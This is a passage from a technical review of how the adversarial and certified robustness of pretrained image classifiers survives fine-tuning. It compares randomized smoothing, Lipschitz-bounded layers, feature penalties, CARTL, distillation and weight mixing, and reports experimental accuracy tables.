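| 102 flowers | 92.2% / 10.1% | 31.9% / 68.7% | 87.5% / 74.4% |
| 47 textures | 68.6% / 20.8% | 31.2% / 44.8% | 66.5% / 54.7% |

Certified accuracy can exceed clean accuracy here only because the two figures describe different classifiers. Certified accuracy was 6 to 24 points higher with mixed pretraining. Some of this difference may have other causes, since the standard weights came from a different training procedure and a network with a different kind of normalisation.

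### The gap between the two stages

Qiu and colleagues attribute the losses to differences between the pretraining and fine-tuning images. If a network is pretrained only on noisy images, it has to change a lot to classify clean ones well, and it loses its robustness to noise as it does. If it is pretrained on both kinds, fine-tuning on clean images requires only small changes. The results fit this explanation, but they didn't measure how far the weights or features moved, so it is plausible but not established.

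The type of normalisation made an even larger difference. Normalisation layers rescale the values inside a network by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. Batch normalisation calculates these from a whole batch of images, while layer and group normalisation calculate them from each image separately. After mixed pretraining and clean fine-tuning, a network with batch normalisation had a clean accuracy of 98.3% but a certified accuracy of only 12.3%. Certified accuracy was 71.4% with either layer or group normalisation.

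Suppose a unit's values have a mean of 0 on all images, with a variance of 1 on clean images and 9 on noisy ones. In pretraining, a batch with equal numbers of each has a variance of 5, so batch normalisation divides the values by about 2.2. In fine-tuning, the batches are all clean, so it divides by 1. The same clean image now produces values about 2.2 times as large, and the later layers have to adapt. Layer normalisation scales the image the same way in both stages.

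Another possible cause, which Qiu and colleagues don't discuss, is batch normalisation. At test time, it normally uses averages stored during training. After clean fine-tuning, those averages describe clean images, but certification runs the network on noisy ones. Recalculating the averages on noisy images would show how much of the loss of robustness comes from this mismatch.

Qiu and colleagues recommend replacing batch normalisation whenever robustness has to transfer. They contrast this with Shafahi and colleagues' advice to freeze the features, because Qiu and colleagues' networks with layer normalisation did slightly better when all the weights could change. But they tested robustness to noise, not to attacks such as PGD, so their result doesn't establish that batch normalisation caused the losses in the earlier experiments.

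### Reusing part of an old certificate

A certificate for the original network can sometimes reduce the computation needed to certify the changed one. Ugare and colleagues proved that if the two networks disagree on at most a share ζ of the noisy copies of an image, the agreement p_A can fall by at most ζ. The changed network's majority vote is therefore guaranteed to stay the same within a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p_A − ζ), as long as p_A − ζ is above 50%.

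With σ = 0.25 and an agreement of 90%, the original radius is 0.32. If the networks disagree on at most 1% of the copies, the new radius is at least 0.31. This lower bound falls to 0.13 at 20% disagreement, and at 40% the rule gives no certificate. The radius stays above 0.25 if the networks disagree on no more than about 6% of the copies.

This saves time because a probability close to zero takes fewer samples to estimate. Ugare and colleagues calculate that estimating a probability of 5% to within half a percentage point takes 41,500 samples, compared with 216,900 for a probability of 50%. They used the rule on networks whose weights had been rounded to lower precision. The rounding changed the answer on less than 1% of noisy copies on average. For one CIFAR-10 network, the rule cut the time to certify 500 images from 2.91 to 0.71 hours.

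The method saves less time as the changes to the network grow. When they removed the smallest 20% of the weights from an ImageNet network, it was slower than starting from scratch at two of the three noise levels and only 1% faster at the third. They didn't test fine-tuned networks. The method might help someone who continues training on the same classes, but it can't be used directly for a task with new classes, because the two networks would then be choosing among different classes. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) adapts the idea to models that match images with text.

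### Putting a denoiser in front of the classifier

Fine-tuning is less likely to weaken the guarantee if a separate component removes the noise. In denoised smoothing, which Salman, Sun and colleagues introduced in 2020, each noisy copy first passes through a network trained to remove noise, so the classifier receives something close to a clean image. The certificate covers the denoiser and classifier together, because the smoothing theorem applies to any base classifier, including one made of two networks.

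A user can therefore fine-tune the classifier on clean images in any way and leave the denoiser unchanged. The classifier has no special noise-handling ability for fine-tuning to remove. The user still has to recount the votes, because they now come from the new classifier.

*Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) attributes the suboptimal certified accuracy of denoised smoothing to its heavy dependence on how well the denoiser works. In the comparison by Qiu and colleagues, the original version of denoised smoothing had a certified accuracy of 56% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.25, compared with 61% for ordinary training on noisy images. A denoiser trained on photographs may also do worse on very different images, such as X-rays.

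Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models are already trained to remove noise, which is how they generate images. Qiu and colleagues left this work out of their comparison because it used much more pretraining data. Running a large diffusion model on 100,000 copies of every image takes a lot of compute.

The alternative is to train the classifier itself to handle noise. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* does this with parameter-efficient fine-tuning. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) fine-tunes one set of pretrained weights separately for each noise level. Its loss favors confident predictions that agree across noisy versions of the same image, which increases p_A and so the radius.

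### Smoothing the features

The noise can also go into the backbone alone. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) smooths the feature encoder of a foundation model, and one version adds a ready-made diffusion denoiser. The smoothed encoder averages the features of many noisy copies of an image, which limits how fast its output can change as the image changes.

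If the original features have length at most 1, changing an image by a distance d can move the averaged features by at most √(2/π) × d/σ, or about 0.80d/σ. This limit applies to every image, including images unlike those used in pretraining, and it doesn't depend on the head. The margin condition for frozen backbones requires such an upper bound on feature sensitivity, which an attack can't provide.

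The bound may be too loose to certify much. With σ = 0.25, a change of length 0.25 could move the features by 0.80, while the boundary between two classes is at most 1 away when the head has no constant terms. The average is also estimated from a sample of noisy copies, so the proof must allow for sampling error. If the user fine-tunes the encoder, the limit still holds as long as the feature lengths stay below 1, but the user must recalculate the distances to the boundaries.

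### Layers with a built-in limit

Some networks have a limited Lipschitz constant by design. As Brau and colleagues explain, if no layer can increase the Euclidean distance between two inputs, then neither can the whole network. A linear layer meets this condition when its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any input, is at most 1. For a network whose scores have a Lipschitz constant L, the certified radius is

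$$R = \frac{\text{highest score} - \text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

If L is 1 and the gap between the two scores is 0.5, no change shorter than 0.35 can alter the answer. Certifying an image takes one pass through the network, so 10,000 images take 10,000 passes, while smoothing with 100,000 copies per image would take a billion. The certificate also has no error probability.

Whether the limit survives fine-tuning depends on how the network enforces it. Many designs calculate each weight matrix from other numbers, using a formula that can only produce an orthogonal matrix, which leaves all distances unchanged. For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, one such formula, the Cayley transform, turns a single number a into a rotation by twice the arctangent of a. If fine-tuning changes a from 0.5 to 0.6, the rotation changes from 53 to 62 degrees, but the layer still can't stretch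 distances. Fine-tuning therefore can't break the limit as long as it keeps the formula in place.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) instead store the orthogonal matrices directly and use a special training procedure that keeps them orthogonal. This took much less computation than the formulas and allowed them to build networks with one to two billion weights, when most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 was up to 8 points higher than with earlier designs. But as Hu and colleagues note, an ordinary gradient step generally makes an orthogonal matrix non-orthogonal, so fine-tuning such a network with a standard optimiser could remove the limit.

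Small violations compound across layers. If each of 30 layers can stretch distances by 1%, the bound for the network rises by 35%, and at 10% per layer it rises to 17 times its original value. LoRA can cause a 10% stretch by adding a correction with a largest singular value of 0.1 to an orthogonal matrix. The user could still calculate valid certificates from the new bound, but their radii would be one-seventeenth as large for the same scores.

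Clean accuracy wouldn't reveal a loss of certified robustness. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares two small networks that both scored about 45% on CIFAR-10. The network trained with a method that limits the weights had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, while the one trained with a standard optimiser and a penalty on large weights had a bound of 7,618.8.

Even if the limit on sensitivity survives, the gaps between the scores need checking on the new task. The backbones in the experiments by Nern and colleagues could become far more sensitive on unfamiliar images, but a backbone with a built-in limit of 1 can't. Its scores on those images may be close together, though, which produces small radii. The new head also needs a limit, because otherwise fine-tuning can widen the gaps just by enlarging the head's weights.

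If the head has one too, clean fine-tuning might even help. The network can then widen the gap between two scores only by moving the decision boundary further from the image, so a loss that rewards wide gaps also rewards large certified radii. This follows from the formula, but an experiment would have to show how well it works.

Few existing models could benefit from this guarantee. Hu and colleagues note that attention, the main operation in transformers, has no simple Lipschitz bound, and they replaced it with an operation that shifts features between neighbouring parts of the image. A user can't add the guarantee to an ordinary pretrained transformer by changing how they fine-tune it.

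### Networks trained for interval certificates

Interval propagation calculates a range of possible values for every unit in a network. Each layer multiplies the widths of these ranges by the absolute values of its weights (*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, 2026). *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) finds that the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers in ordinary pretrained networks. Useful certificates therefore require certified training, which trains the network to keep these ranges narrow.

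There seems to be no published study of fine-tuning such a network for a new task. Standard fine-tuning would probably reduce certified accuracy, because the clean loss doesn't depend on the width of the ranges. Suppose a network has ten layers that each leave the width unchanged, and fine-tuning increases the weights so that each layer widens the ranges by 20%. The final ranges would be about six times as wide, and most certificates could fail even if the network were still hard to attack. Continuing certified training on the new task would avoid this but take more compute.

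### Training a student from a robust teacher

Robustness can also pass from one network to another through their outputs. *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati, 2022) describes certified robustness transfer, which trains a new student network to give the same class probabilities as a robust teacher network on noisy training images. If the teacher gives the right class an average probability of 90% on noisy copies of an image, and the student's average is within 5 percentage points of that, the student's average is at least 85%.

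Despite the method's name, the teacher's certificate does not carry over to the student, because the student is a different network and needs its own count of votes. On CIFAR-10, training with the method was on average eight times faster than with SmoothMix, a leading way to train networks for smoothing. One student had a certified accuracy of 69.57% at a radius of 0.25, compared with 68.25% for the teacher and 66.79% for the same design trained with SmoothMix.

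Vaishnavi and colleagues transferred robustness from a teacher network to a student with a different design, using the same images and classes for both. Someone with a new task would therefore first need a teacher that is robust on that task. The method could still save money for a company that uses noisy images to adapt one network and then wants several smaller versions of it.

The teacher doesn't have to be certifiable. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) combines certified training with guidance from a teacher whose robustness has only been tested against attacks. This improved the average balance between certified robustness and ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and a reduced version of ImageNet. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also obtains high certified accuracy with such teachers, but reports that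 the students still fall short of their teachers at larger perturbation sizes. These results suggest that a robust foundation model that nobody can certify could still serve as a teacher, if the user is willing to run certified training on the new task.

### Certifying a range of weights in advance

A proof still holds after fine-tuning if it already covers the new weights. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) calculates an allowed range for each weight and proves that every network within these ranges meets a stated requirement. A user can then fine-tune on any data with any method, as long as they move any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest allowed value.

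Their experiments required accuracy on the original task, not robustness to altered images. In one test, they trained linear classifiers to detect hate speech from the features of five language models, then updated the classifiers on other datasets. The proofs guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the original dataset, but obtaining this guarantee sometimes lowered accuracy on the new one.

The same approach could in principle also cover altered images. For example, if a classifier has one weight between 0.8 and 1.2 and one input between 0.9 and 1.1, its score always lies between 0.72 and 1.32. If the threshold for a class is 0.5, no combination of permitted fine-tuning and permitted attack can change the answer. In a deep network, however, uncertainty about both the weights and the image would widen the calculated ranges at every layer.

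Even without an attack, deep networks were difficult for Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, who warn that the early layers may get such narrow weight ranges that they are effectively frozen. In their CIFAR-10 and language experiments, they updated only the last layer. A proof of this kind also can't guarantee good accuracy on the new task, because the weights needed for it may lie outside the allowed ranges.

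*SafeAdapt* (2026) extends the method to systems that learn to choose actions, and requires that the chosen actions remain safe. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) applies randomized smoothing to a model's weights instead of its inputs, to guarantee that its abilities won't collapse if fine-tuning moves the weights less than a certain distance. This distance is measured over all the weights together, so changing each of a billion weights by just 0.0001 moves the model a Euclidean distance of about 3.2. A guarantee that holds only for small distances may therefore not cover most full fine-tuning.

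## Can robustness be kept without adversarial training on the new task?

Freezing a robust backbone usually lowers clean accuracy, while full fine-tuning on clean images often destroys the robustness. Several methods seek a compromise by training on clean images of the new task while restricting how the backbone can change. Training on clean images avoids the computation needed to run attacks at every step.

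### Penalising changes to the features

Shafahi and colleagues adapted a method called learning without forgetting. It comes from research on continual learning, which trains one network on a series of tasks. They keep a copy of the robust backbone, g₀, and penalise the new backbone g when its features differ from the old ones:

$$\min_{W,\,g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[L(W g(x),\, y) + \lambda\,\|g(x) - g_0(x)\|_2\right]$$

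The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at zero, the method is ordinary full fine-tuning, and with λ very large, the features can hardly change, as in linear probing. The training has three steps.

1. Pass every training image of the new task through g₀ once and store its features.
2. Train only the new head for 10,000 steps.
3. Train the backbone and head together for another 10,000 steps with the penalty, leaving the batch normalisation parameters unchanged.

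This takes little more computation than standard fine-tuning. However, the stored features were computed from the exact training images, so Shafahi and colleagues had to train without data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies, such as shifted or mirrored ones), which usually improves clean accuracy.

Tests of the method used robust networks pretrained on all of CIFAR-100 or on half of its classes. Robust accuracy is accuracy against 20-step PGD attacks with perturbations of up to 8/255.

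| Penalty strength λ | CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10: clean / robust | Half of CIFAR-100 → other half: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 86.15% / 4.70% | 73.30% / 1.92% |
| 0.005 | 79.35% / 17.61% | 66.96% / 10.52% |
| 0.01 | 77.73% / 17.55% | 63.32% / 15.68% |
| 0.1 | 73.39% / 18.62% | 55.14% / 17.26% |
| Frozen backbone | 72.05% / 17.70% | 58.48% / 15.86% |

With a well-chosen penalty, clean accuracy was 7 points higher than with a frozen backbone on CIFAR-10 and 5 points higher on the other half of CIFAR-100, at almost the same robust accuracy. But the right penalty strength, λ, depends on the task. A value of 0.005 worked well on CIFAR-10 but lowered robust accuracy by 5 points on the CIFAR-100 split. A user can't detect this loss from clean accuracy, and so would have to attack several candidate models to choose λ.

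Shafahi and colleagues also used the penalty to improve a robust CIFAR-100 classifier on CIFAR-100 itself. With λ = 0.00005, clean accuracy rose from 59.87% to 61.71%. Robust accuracy rose from 22.76% to 23.44% under PGD and fell from 23.16% to 22.94% under the same attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss, so robustness stayed about the same. On CIFAR-10, the same λ also preserved robustness but raised clean accuracy by only 0.8 points.

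### What the penalty leaves uncontrolled

The penalty compares old and new features only on unaltered images, while robustness depends on altered ones. By the triangle inequality, the distance that an attack δ moves the new features is at most the sum of three distances:

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\| \;\le\; \|g(x+\delta)-g_0(x+\delta)\| + \|g_0(x+\delta)-g_0(x)\| + \|g_0(x)-g(x)\|$$

The penalty directly reduces ‖g₀(x) − g(x)‖, the change in the clean image's features. Adversarial pretraining keeps ‖g₀(x+δ) − g₀(x)‖ small, at least on images like those used in pretraining. But the loss does not limit ‖g(x+δ) − g₀(x+δ)‖, the difference between the new and old features on the altered image, because training never uses altered images.

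For example, suppose an image is a single number, the old backbone is g₀(x) = x, and all the training images are whole numbers. If the new backbone is g(x) = x + 5 sin(2πx), the two agree on every training image, so the penalty is zero. Yet changing x from 1 to 1.05 moves the old feature by 0.05 and the new one by about 1.6.

Real fine-tuning is unlikely to produce anything so extreme. The new backbone starts as a copy of the old one, changes in small steps, and has to match hundreds of features on thousands of images, so the difference g − g₀ will often vary smoothly between neighbouring images. If it changes by at most K per unit of distance, feature sensitivity can rise by at most K times the length of δ. The penalty therefore helps if keeping the difference small on the training images also keeps K small. It did so in these experiments, but no theorem guarantees it.

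A repair that takes little compute might be to apply a penalty on randomly noisy images as well. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) provides some evidence against this. It fine-tunes models robust to one attack to withstand another as well. A penalty on attacked images raised accuracy against both attacks together by as much as 8.66 points, while one based on random noise lowered it for many pairs of attacks. That fine-tuning already included attacks, so the result may not carry over to clean fine-tuning. Still, random noise rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose.

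### Stopping layers from enlarging differences

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *CARTL*, change both pretraining and fine-tuning. They freeze the early layers, h, and retrain the last few blocks on clean images of the new task. To prepare the frozen layers, they add a term to the adversarial training loss L_AT that penalises the distance an attack moves their output:

$$L_{\text{AT}} + \lambda\,\|h(x+\delta) - h(x)\|_2$$

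In fine-tuning, they limit how much the retrained layers can enlarge any movement that remains. They rescale each weight matrix W to

$$\beta\,\frac{W}{\sigma(W)},$$

where σ(W) is the largest singular value of W. If β is 1, the matrix can't enlarge distances, and if β is 0.4 it shrinks them to 40% or less. Suppose an attack moves the frozen layers' output by 1.0. Two layers that each stretch it by 1.5 would turn this into 2.25, while two layers with β = 0.4 would leave at most 0.16.

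The limit is only approximate for convolutional layers because Chen and colleagues treat each filter as a row of a matrix, which ignores the overlap between the image patches that the filter covers. A three-by-three filter with nine weights of 1/3 has a length of 1, so it satisfies the limit for β = 1, but it triples a uniform change in brightness. Batch normalisation can also enlarge distances when it divides by a small standard deviation. The constraint may make a network more robust, but it does not provide a certificate of robustness.

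The main experiment transferred a robust network from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, with 100-step PGD at 8/255 as the attack.

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Last 4 blocks: clean / robust | Last 6 blocks: clean / robust | Last 8 blocks: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Standard | 83.22% / 25.23% | 86.92% / 25.38% | 90.82% / 18.54% |
| Adversarial | Constrained | 83.72% / 26.29% | 86.87% / 27.95% | 90.92% / 29.97% |
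| Adversarial, with feature penalty | Constrained | 85.51% / 28.47% | 87.79% / 30.94% | 91.30% / 29.34% |

Freezing the early layers was already a good compromise. When Chen and colleagues retrained eight blocks, the constraint added 11 points of robust accuracy without lowering clean accuracy. The special pretraining added about 2 to 3 points with four or six blocks and nothing with eight. This is encouraging for people who download a finished backbone and can't change its pretraining, because they can still use the constraint. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* assumes this situation.

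Chen and colleagues also found that batch normalisation can make a frozen backbone less robust, because its stored averages keep changing during fine-tuning unless they are frozen too. In a transfer from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, freezing the averages in the early layers raised robust accuracy from 3.88% to 9.22%. Freezing the scaling parameters of the later normalisation layers as well raised it to 11.52%, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. On GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, the two changes together raised robust accuracy by 4 points but lowered clean accuracy by the same amount. Qiu and colleagues had linked batch normalisation to lost robustness against noise, and these results extend the link to attacks.

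In four other transfers, Chen and colleagues compared their method with the feature penalty of Shafahi and colleagues and with standard fine-tuning of the last six blocks.

| Transfer | Feature penalty: clean / robust | Standard, last 6 blocks: clean / robust | CARTL: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | 85.90% / 6.67% | 92.83% / 17.64% | 93.96% / 22.21% |
| CIFAR-100 → GTSRB | 70.34% / 15.85% | 80.40% / 30.25% | 83.07% / 47.34% |
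| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 94.32% / 4.68% | 94.86% / 11.52% | 94.76% / 21.65% |
| GTSRB → SVHN | 81.80% / 1.08% | 93.91% / 6.08% | 94.07% / 15.26% |

The feature penalty gave the least robust model and the lowest clean accuracy in every row. The method depends heavily on λ, and the comparison includes only one result per task. A stronger penalty might have kept more robustness, but it would probably have lowered clean accuracy further.

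### Copying the features of a robust teacher

Matching features on clean images can even make a new network robust from scratch. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*, train a student network with random starting weights to reproduce the features of a robust teacher. (Their work on certified robustness, described earlier, matches class probabilities on noisy images instead.) The loss is

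$$\lambda\,L(S(x),\, y) + d\big(g_S(x),\, g_T(x)\big),$$

where S is the student, g_S and g_T are the backbones of the student and teacher, and d is a measure of distance. For CIFAR-10 they used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of features and ignores their lengths. If the lists have different lengths, an extra layer makes them match.

The table compares ways of training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The attack is AutoPGD, one of the four in AutoAttack, at 8/255.

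| Training | Time | Clean / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1,808 minutes | 85.50% / 48.38% |
| Adversarial training with a faster procedure | 193 minutes | 83.73% / 50.47% |
| Matching a robust VGG11 | 30 minutes | 76.17% / 49.30% |
| Matching a robust ResNet-18 | 32 minutes | 80.32% / 48.67% |

The students were about as robust as adversarially trained networks, although they were never trained on attacked images. They lost between 3 and 9 points of clean accuracy. The times exclude the teacher's training. With that training included, feature matching was on average 2.7 times as fast as the faster adversarial procedure.

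This is the best evidence that matching features on clean images can preserve robustness without explicit control over altered images. It doesn't always work, though. With a robust ResNet-50 as the teacher and an ℓ2 attack of size 1, a ResNet-50 student had a robust accuracy of 47.54%, but a VGG11 student had only 23.74%. Vaishnavi and colleagues suggest that simpler networks struggle to learn a complex teacher's features.

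Vaishnavi and colleagues also show that a weak attack can overstate robustness. In distillation, a more common technique, the student copies the teacher's class probabilities after both networks divide their scores by a number called the temperature. Students trained this way on clean images seemed fairly robust at first, because training at a high temperature had produced very large scores that made the attack's gradients vanish. When the attack used the training temperature of 30, robust accuracy fell to 2.83% for the student of a ResNet-18.

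In all these experiments, the student learned the teacher's own task. Someone with a new task would first need a teacher that is robust on it, or would have to match a robust backbone's features on the new images, as Shafahi and colleagues do. Vaishnavi and colleagues mention a method by Chan, Tay and Ong that transfers robustness between tasks. It trains the student so that the gradients of its loss with respect to the image match those of a robust teacher. These gradients describe how the loss changes near the image, which a comparison of clean features leaves out.

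### Changing one layer and mixing the weights

Another way to limit the damage is to change only weights that matter little for robustness. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, call their version RiFT. They score each layer i by how much the worst small change to its weights raises the loss under attack, R:

$$\text{criticality}_i = \max_{\|\Delta\theta_i\|_2 \,\le\, 0.1\,\|\theta_i\|_2} R(\theta + \Delta\theta_i) - R(\theta)$$

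They then fine-tune the layer with the lowest score on clean images and freeze the rest. Finally, they mix the old weights with the fine-tuned ones:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

They choose the α that gives the highest clean accuracy without lowering robust accuracy by more than 0.1 points. The chosen α usually lies between 0.6 and 0.9.

The scores vary widely between layers. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the worst change to one layer lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points, while the worst change to another lowered it by 53.03 points, nearly all of it. Fine-tuning the least critical layer raised clean accuracy from 81.46% to 83.44%, while robust accuracy under ten-step PGD barely changed, from 53.63% to 53.65%. Across three network designs, clean accuracy rose by an average of 1.2 points on CIFAR-10, 2.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.9 on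 Tiny ImageNet.

The rule for choosing α requires robust accuracy to stay nearly unchanged, so the finding is that clean accuracy can rise by this much within that limit. The choice of layer may matter less than the scores suggest. Fine-tuning all the layers gave 83.56% clean accuracy and 52.66% robust accuracy, a loss of only one point in robustness. That loss exceeds the 0.1-point limit, so Zhu and colleagues apparently didn't choose α the same way for this comparison, and some of RiFT's advantage may come from the mixing.

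Full fine-tuning did so little harm here because the network was fine-tuned on the dataset it had already been trained on, with a low learning rate and ten passes over the data. A new task requires larger changes to the network, and Zhu and colleagues didn't test one. Scoring the layers also takes about as much compute as 5n passes over the data for n layers, or roughly 100 passes for a ResNet-18. Nine epochs of adversarial training with ten-step PGD would take about the same amount.

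Mixing weights is simple enough to combine with any of these methods, but choosing α requires testing the mixed models' robustness with an attack. Pan's experiment shows that the training loss can stay almost flat while robustness collapses, so the loss is a poor guide for choosing α. For a new task, only the backbones can be mixed, because the old and new heads predict different classes.

*Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) averages the weights of more than two classifiers with different kinds of robustness. By changing the proportions, a user can choose how robust the result is to each type of attack without further training. The method adjusts robustness that the classifiers already have, so at least one of them must already be robust.

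Merging models for different tasks can raise clean accuracy without improving robustness. *Mixup Model Merge* (2025) merges language models specialised in mathematics and code, then tests the result on classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Choosing the merging proportions at random raised accuracy from 57.68% to 78.21%. But when an attack altered words in the task instructions, accuracy was slightly lower with random proportions, at 49.20% instead of 50.92%.

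### Robustness over a series of tasks

Continual learning poses a related problem, because a network has to stay robust on old tasks while it learns new ones. Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, observe that robustness on earlier data is easily lost when the weights change. Their method, Double Gradient Projection, restricts each layer's weight change ΔW with two conditions:

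$$X\,\Delta W = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial X}{\partial x}\,\Delta W = 0$$

Here X is the layer's input when the network processes an old image x. The condition on X preserves the network's output on that image, and the condition on the derivative preserves how the output responds to tiny changes in the image. The feature penalty does not preserve this response. To enforce both conditions, the method removes the part of each training step that would violate them. For example, if the protected direction is (1, 0), a step of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

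In practice, Ru and colleagues protect only the most important directions, and they sum the derivatives over all pixels to save computation. Even exact conditions would cover only very small changes to the image, because the network may respond differently to larger ones. The method preserves robustness on old tasks, but it still trains each new task with a defence such as adversarial training, which takes a lot of computation.

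Projection may not prevent all forgetting either. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) finds that training on a new task acts like an attack on the network's knowledge of old tasks, because the updates tend to follow the directions that harm that knowledge most. Projection removes only part of this effect. The paper studies the loss of ordinary accuracy, so it is an open question whether the same holds for robustness.

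In *SHIELD*, Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) aim to preserve robustness certificates. One network generates the weights of a separate classifier for each task, and a penalty discourages changes to the classifiers for earlier tasks. They state that an old certificate still holds after an update if no class score changes by more than half the certified margin, which is the smallest lead the correct class's score has over any other class's score under attack.

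As printed, the condition measures the change in scores only on the unaltered image, so it doesn't guarantee robustness. The feature penalty has the same gap. Suppose the right class leads by 1 on every allowed version of an image. An update could leave the scores on the original unchanged but make the lead fall by 20 for every unit of change in one pixel value. The condition would still hold, but changing that pixel by 0.1 would turn the lead into −1. The condition would work if it required every score to change by less than half the margin on every allowed version of the image.

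Krukowski and colleagues tested their classifiers with both AutoAttack and PGD, and report up to twice the robust accuracy of earlier methods. But they train on every new task with interval bounds, which is a form of robust training even though it needs no attacks.

### When clean fine-tuning is enough

None of the methods that train only on clean images has a full AutoAttack result in the experiments above. Shafahi et al. used PGD and the Carlini–Wagner loss, Chen et al. and Zhu et al. used PGD, and Vaishnavi et al. used one component of AutoAttack. The robust accuracies reported for these methods are therefore probably too high.

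Even under PGD, these methods reach much lower robust accuracy than adversarial training when the new dataset is large. CARTL's best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 30.94%, with a clean accuracy of 87.79%. Zhu and colleagues adversarially trained the same architecture directly on CIFAR-10 and got a robust accuracy of 55.40% and a clean accuracy of 87.41%. The attacks used different numbers of steps, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 24 points.

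Shafahi and colleagues found, using frozen backbones, that the case for clean fine-tuning is stronger when data are scarce. When Chen and colleagues cut CIFAR-10 to a half, a fifth and a tenth of its size, CARTL still outperformed the feature penalty and standard fine-tuning, though at a tenth it was only slightly more robust than standard fine-tuning.

The new task should also resemble the old one. A backbone pretrained on traffic signs gave at most 15.26% robust accuracy on house numbers, less than the roughly 20% a model would get by always predicting the most common digit. Restricting fine-tuning can't preserve robustness that the backbone never had on the new images.

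Small attacks should be easier to withstand, because the uncontrolled movement of the features can grow only as fast as the change in the image. But small attacks also reduce the compute needed for adversarial fine-tuning. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) fine-tuned a robust transformer on Caltech256 with either a one-step attack or PGD. Robustness with the one-step attack was 0.0 points lower than with PGD at a perturbation size of 2/255, 0.1 points lower at 4/255 and 1.1 points lower at 8/255. The one-step attack adds only about one extra pass through the network per training step, so someone with enough data and control over training has little reason to fine-tune without attacks.

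For users who can't change the backbone, *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) puts a robust auto-encoder, a network that reconstructs its input, in front of the unchanged foundation model. Training the auto-encoder requires no access to the foundation model, so the method could also suit models offered only as an online service.

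## What does adversarial training during fine-tuning add?

A model fine-tuned on clean images can keep some of its backbone's robustness. Fine-tuning it on adversarially attacked versions of the new images can make it more robust. If this adds enough robustness, an ordinary backbone would do as well as a robust one, and robust pretraining would be unnecessary.

### Inherited and new robustness

Hua and colleagues tried to separate the robustness inherited from pretraining from the robustness added by fine-tuning. They adapted a ViT and a Swin transformer, both adversarially pretrained on ImageNet at 4/255, to CIFAR-10 and Caltech256 by full fine-tuning, linear probing and four parameter-efficient methods. They ran each method once on clean images and once on images attacked with seven-step PGD at 8/255. They count the robust accuracy after clean fine-tuning as inherited, and whatever adversarial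 fine-tuning adds to it as new.

The table shows robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255, first for clean fine-tuning and then for adversarial fine-tuning. The number in brackets is the gain from adversarial fine-tuning as a share of the second figure.

| Method | Swin, Caltech256 | Swin, CIFAR-10 | ViT, Caltech256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.2% → 49.1% (99.7% new) | 0.9% → 59.1% (98.4%) | 6.4% → 36.7% (82.5%) |
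| Prompt tuning | 11.5% → 53.1% (78.3%) | 14.6% → 57.4% (74.5%) | 9.0% → 46.8% (80.9%) |
| Linear probing | 47.1% → 54.5% (13.5%) | 21.9% → 37.3% (41.3%) | 32.7% → 48.2% (32.1%) |

Linear probing inherits most of its robustness from the pretrained backbone, while full fine-tuning seems to get nearly all of its robustness from adversarial training. But the subtraction understates the backbone's contribution to full fine-tuning, because it counts only the robustness that survives training on clean images. Adversarial fine-tuning penalizes the loss of robustness, which clean training does not, so it may preserve robust features that clean fine-tuning would have destroyed.

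Comparing a robust backbone with an ordinary one under the same adversarial fine-tuning gives a better estimate of how much robust pretraining contributes. When Hua and colleagues fully fine-tuned both on attacked Caltech256 images, the ordinary Swin reached 34.8% robust accuracy and the robust Swin reached 49.1%. Robust pretraining therefore added 14 points, or 29% of the final figure, whereas the subtraction put its share at only 0.3%. The same comparison puts its share at 65% for prompt tuning and 99% for linear probing.

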